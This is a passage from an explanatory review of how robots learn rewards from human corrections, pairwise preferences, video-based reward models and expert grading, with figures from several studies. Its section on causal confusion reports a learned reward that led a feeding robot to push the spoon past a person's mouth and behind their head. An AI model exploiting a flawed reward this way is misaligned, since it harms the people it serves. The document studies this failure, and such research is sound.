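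This can go wrong if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes the arm because she wants it farther away from her. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from her. It can only interpret the push using the features it has, so it infers that she wants the arm closer to the table.

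Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. As *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains, such methods compare the robot's hypotheses without considering whether any of them is right. Both papers propose that the robot estimate how well its features can explain a correction, and learn little from one that they explain badly. In a user study with a real arm, this reduced unintended learning. But a robot that ignores the push still doesn't know that the woman wants more room, so somebody has to add the missing feature.

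### Choosing between two attempts

Corrections require some skill, whereas almost anyone can watch two attempts and choose the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind *B-Pref*'s random script. With β = 1, it can be written as

P(B preferred) / P(A preferred) = exp(r(B) − r(A))

where r is the total reward of an attempt. If the detour around the laptop has a total of 2 and the route over it has a total of 1, people should choose the detour 73% of the time. The script turns known totals into choices, whereas a reward model learns the totals from the choices people actually made.

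The fitted gap between two attempts' total rewards depends on how consistently people choose one over the other, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 99% of viewers prefer the smoother of two harmless motions, the gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If some viewers miss a splash on the keyboard, so that only 73% choose the attempt without the splash, the gap is about 1. A robot trained on these rewards would accept the splash in exchange for the smoother motion, which is as wrong as the result of a badly chosen penalty, even though nobody set this weight.

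Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, collect preferences during training on a real arm. A person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot is about to do something undesirable. The system stores the person's action as preferred and the action the robot was about to take as rejected. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning from a success reward, training then reduces

β × (distance from the preferred action − distance from the rejected action)

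where β is a "gate" that depends on the situation. At the moments when people intervened, the gate's target is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the extra future reward the program expects from the person's action compared with the policy's. If the two look equally good, the target is 0.5. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero.

After training, the robot worked without help and succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best of five other methods scored 100%, 46% and 66%, so the advantage is clear only for the ball.

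The bell task also had a criterion for the path, because a robot that comes in from the side can knock the bell over. Mo and colleagues show that a policy trained without preferences often slid sideways near the bell, while theirs came down from above. But their results table gives only success rates and times, and two other methods also reached 100% success, so we can't tell from it how much the preferences improved the path.

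The gate could work poorly for criteria unrelated to success. Its target depends on the expected success reward, so a correction that helps the robot reach its goal gets more weight than one that only protects a laptop. If the protective correction also delays the cup, its weight falls below one half. The correction would still have some influence, because the success reward is at most 1, which should keep the target above roughly 0.27.

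### Reward models that watch video

General learned reward models are meant to work on many tasks without new features or comparisons for each. They take a video of the robot and a written instruction and return a score, often for every frame.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three of these models with people's judgements from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots at several sites. A RoboArena evaluator chooses a task, runs several policies on the same robot without knowing which is which, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Of the three reward models, ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them, GVL prompts a general AI model, in this case GPT-5, and Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels.

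Tian and colleagues took pairs of attempts that an evaluator had scored differently and measured the fraction of pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the evaluator. Guessing would give 0.5. For picking up and placing objects, the models scored between 0.72 and 0.77. For pouring and for turning objects to a new position, they scored in the low to mid 0.6s, and for using tools, between 0.52 and 0.62.

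The best achievable score is also below 1 because people disagree. Agreement between the annotators in Navasardyan and colleagues' study was 88%. The scoring may also disadvantage the models, because it adds up the rewards of all frames and a slow, clumsy attempt can have more frames. Neither point explains why agreement is so much lower for using tools than for placing objects.

In two recordings, the models fail to penalize mistakes. In the first, the instruction is to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards. In the second, a robot pours nuts from a cup onto a plate and spills some outside it, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The lid case is more worrying because the instruction explicitly ruled out the collision.

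The way these models learn makes such mistakes likely. ReWiND's training target for frame t of a T-frame demonstration is t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. If a demonstrator spills something halfway through and then finishes, the target keeps rising through the spill. A common test of reward models also misses this problem, because it checks whether the reward rises over time in successful videos, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score.

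Tian and colleagues argue that the main cause is that robotics datasets usually leave out failures, so the training data contains too little bad behaviour. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They obtained these rewards by having the model score pairs of attempts several times and keeping a set of scores that matched the human preference.

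The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they may help less with an unfamiliar task. Tian and colleagues also address the objection that the real problem is missing information, such as force and touch, by replying that the human evaluators judged well without it. That is convincing for spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but an evaluator would probably also miss a finger pressing too hard on a stove button.

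### Where the failures come from

Three projects get their examples of failure in different ways. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) makes most of its failures from successful recordings. For example, it pairs a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to clean the pot, so the video counts as a failure. It also cuts videos short and adds real attempts from RoboArena. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses many real failures, and *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) generates its failures by running the policy π0.5 in simulation.

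| Project | Source of failures | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Successful videos with the wrong instruction or a missing ending, plus real attempts | How closely the final state matches the instruction, from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer | Real failed attempts, plus successful videos run partly backwards or paired with the wrong instruction | Progress, success, and which of two attempts is better |
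| RoboFailAtlas | 85,969 failed attempts in simulation | Progress, success, the types of fault, and whether the robot recovered |

Without the manufactured failures, the average error of a smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. When the larger version provided the reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person giving the reward, success reached 75% and 90%.

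But a video that stops early shows an unfinished task rather than a carelessly performed one, and a wrong instruction adds no spills or collisions. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also give every recording from their largest source the top mark because they are all demonstrations. Their scale does not account for what happens during the task, so a cup that passed over a laptop and arrived safely would score 5.

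Robometer can learn from failures that nobody has scored, because its training only requires ranking a successful attempt above a failed one. Liang and colleagues tested how well its rewards ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. Kendall's τ was 0.31 for a version trained only to predict progress, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 with real failures as well. When a real arm had to put a bowl on the table, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object.

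Robometer compares two real attempts at the same task only if they differ in outcome or progress score. It therefore never pairs two successful attempts with full progress scores, even if the robot spilled something in one of them. Fan and colleagues did pair safe and unsafe successes when they retrained π0.5, but their labels came from coded safety rules.

RoboFailAtlas has the most detailed labels. For 29,500 of the attempts, they record when each fault occurred, which of 36 types it was and whether the robot recovered, so a successful attempt can still contain faults. An AI model drafted the labels and people checked some of them. Two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and the drafts agreed with the reviewers' final verdicts 82.2% of the time. The reward is then

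change in progress + predicted success at the end − penalties for predicted faults

Across five simulated tasks, policies trained on this reward succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on the same reward without the penalties. This is good evidence that penalising faults helps a robot finish a task, but it doesn't show that the robot finishes more carefully.

Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier reward models did badly on their test recordings. RoboReward's larger version was barely better than chance at telling successes from failures. Their new model was almost perfect, but they had trained it on the same 50 tasks, so the comparison mainly shows how poorly reward models transfer to new settings. The new model's success labels also come from RoboTwin's checks, so it will learn the kinds of mistake Song and colleagues found in those checks.

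### Grading how well the robot did it

Other researchers ask people to grade the whole performance. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts watched each of more than 6,000 recordings and gave it a mark from 1 to 10. They considered whether the robot finished the task, how smoothly and quickly it moved, and whether it visibly hit or dropped anything.

The researchers then compared several automatic scores with the average expert mark, using rank correlation:

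| Score | Correlation with expert marks |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Physical measurements, with weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| The same measurements, with weights fitted to expert rankings | 0.90 |
| One expert compared with the other nine | 0.91 |

The increase from 0.78 to 0.90 is the clearest evidence here for learning from people's judgements. Only the weights and penalties on the measurements changed, yet the fitted score agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another.

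These correlations are probably higher than they would be for successes alone, since 37% of the recordings are failures and everyone gives those low scores. The experts also knew each outcome and followed the same written criteria. Their agreement shows that people can apply given criteria consistently, but people who had to write their own criteria might choose quite different ones.

Navasardyan and colleagues compared two reward models' scores with one reviewer's ranking of 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks. Over all the attempts, the correlation was 0.73 for Robometer and 0.41 for RoboReward. Among the successful attempts, both correlations fell to 0.22, while counting retries gave 0.78. With one reviewer and three tasks, the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that the models' scores depend much more on whether the robot finished the task than on how it did so.

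They also asked eleven general AI models to label harm and retries in all 2,301 recordings. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, judged completion with 90% accuracy (averaged over successes and failures) and rarely reported harm where there was none. But it correctly labelled only 34% of the recordings with severe harm, so a robot trained on its labels would often not receive the penalty for severe harm.

People also miss things. Navasardyan and colleagues' quality score, which deducts points for retries and harm, agreed with the two annotators' choices 80% of the time. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked a brief collision or retry. RoboArena's evaluators also often called two successes equal when the score rated one lower, mostly for a retry or minor harm. The evaluators may not have noticed the difference or may not have minded it, and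 a designer would need to know which, but a label of "equal" doesn't record the reason.

### Cues that happen to fit

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices almost perfectly can train a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in three simulated tasks, including the spoon-feeding task from Assistive Gym. They used a coded reward to label more than 52,000 pairs of attempts, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained policies on the learned reward.

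| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with coded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, not a smaller distance. The signed difference is 10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 for a spoon at the mouth and −10 for a spoon 10 cm behind it. Rewarding smaller values correctly ranks the second position above the first but wrongly ranks the third highest, and the data contained few examples like the third. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

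Testing on new pairs didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then searched for the behavior with the highest learned reward, which led the robot to behavior the data didn't cover. The learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

The same could happen with the cup. If every detour in the training clips is also slow, "go slowly" predicts people's choices as well as "avoid the laptop", and a robot could then carry the cup slowly over the keyboard. The clips need to include fast detours and slow crossings to separate the two explanations. Tien and colleagues recommend covering more kinds of behaviour and asking for new judgements during training. Christiano and colleagues also collect comparisons during training, which would give people a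 chance to object to the spoon behind the head.

Extra inputs make the problem worse. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds that didn't affect the true reward. This conflicts with the work on physical corrections, where the robot needed more features to interpret the push. A camera image contains nearly everything a person might care about, but also a vast number of irrelevant details that could happen to match their choices.

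Designers of newer models guard against some of these cues. When Robometer compares attempts, Liang and colleagues give it the same number of frames from every video so that it can't use length as a sign of quality. They had to anticipate this cue, just as a programmer has to anticipate a hazard before coding a penalty for it.

### Whose judgement

In Jain and colleagues' checkout study, five people rated the paths they had taught the robot and the paths the others had taught it. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Some of this gap probably reflects how well each person taught the robot, not just differences in taste, because two of the five rated the others' paths above their own. Two people also gave low marks to a system trained on an expert's ratings.

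People sometimes disagree about what counts as completing a task. Navasardyan and colleagues required the goal to hold at the end, but they describe cases where a RoboArena evaluator could count lifting an object as a success even if the robot then dropped it.

A single reward model has to combine such judgements. Suppose six people in ten prefer the fast route over the laptop and four prefer the detour. The Bradley-Terry model gives the fast route a total reward 0.4 higher, so a policy that maximises this reward always takes the fast route, even if the laptop belongs to someone who prefers the detour. Training a separate set of weights for each person avoids this problem, and the checkout study suggests that it takes only minutes per task when the features already exist.

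### What moves into the data

Learning from people's judgements seems to work best for correcting wrong weights. *Eval-Actions* fitted its weights to experts' rankings, so the experts never had to state how many seconds a collision was worth. Judgements can help set thresholds in a similar way, since someone who can't say how far a cup may tilt can still reject attempts where it tilts too far.

A missing criterion is harder to learn. A robot can learn to avoid the laptop only if some recordings show a cup passing over it, the people judging them notice and object, and the model's inputs include the laptop. Video can meet these conditions for the laptop but usually not for excessive force, where a coded limit is better if a sensor or simulator can measure the force. Tian and colleagues likewise expect that rules in signal temporal logic and learned rewards could complement each other.

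Learning also leaves designers with many of the choices they used to make in reward code. They decide which attempts to compare, what the graders should look for, and whether a score covers the whole attempt or only its end. RoboReward's five-point scale rates only the final state, so it leaves out what happens along the way, as a geometric goal condition does. This omission is easy to see in the written scale but harder to find in the trained model. Anyone can check that Meta-World's formula has no term for a laptop, but with the model, someone has to show it a cup passing over a laptop and see whether the score drops.
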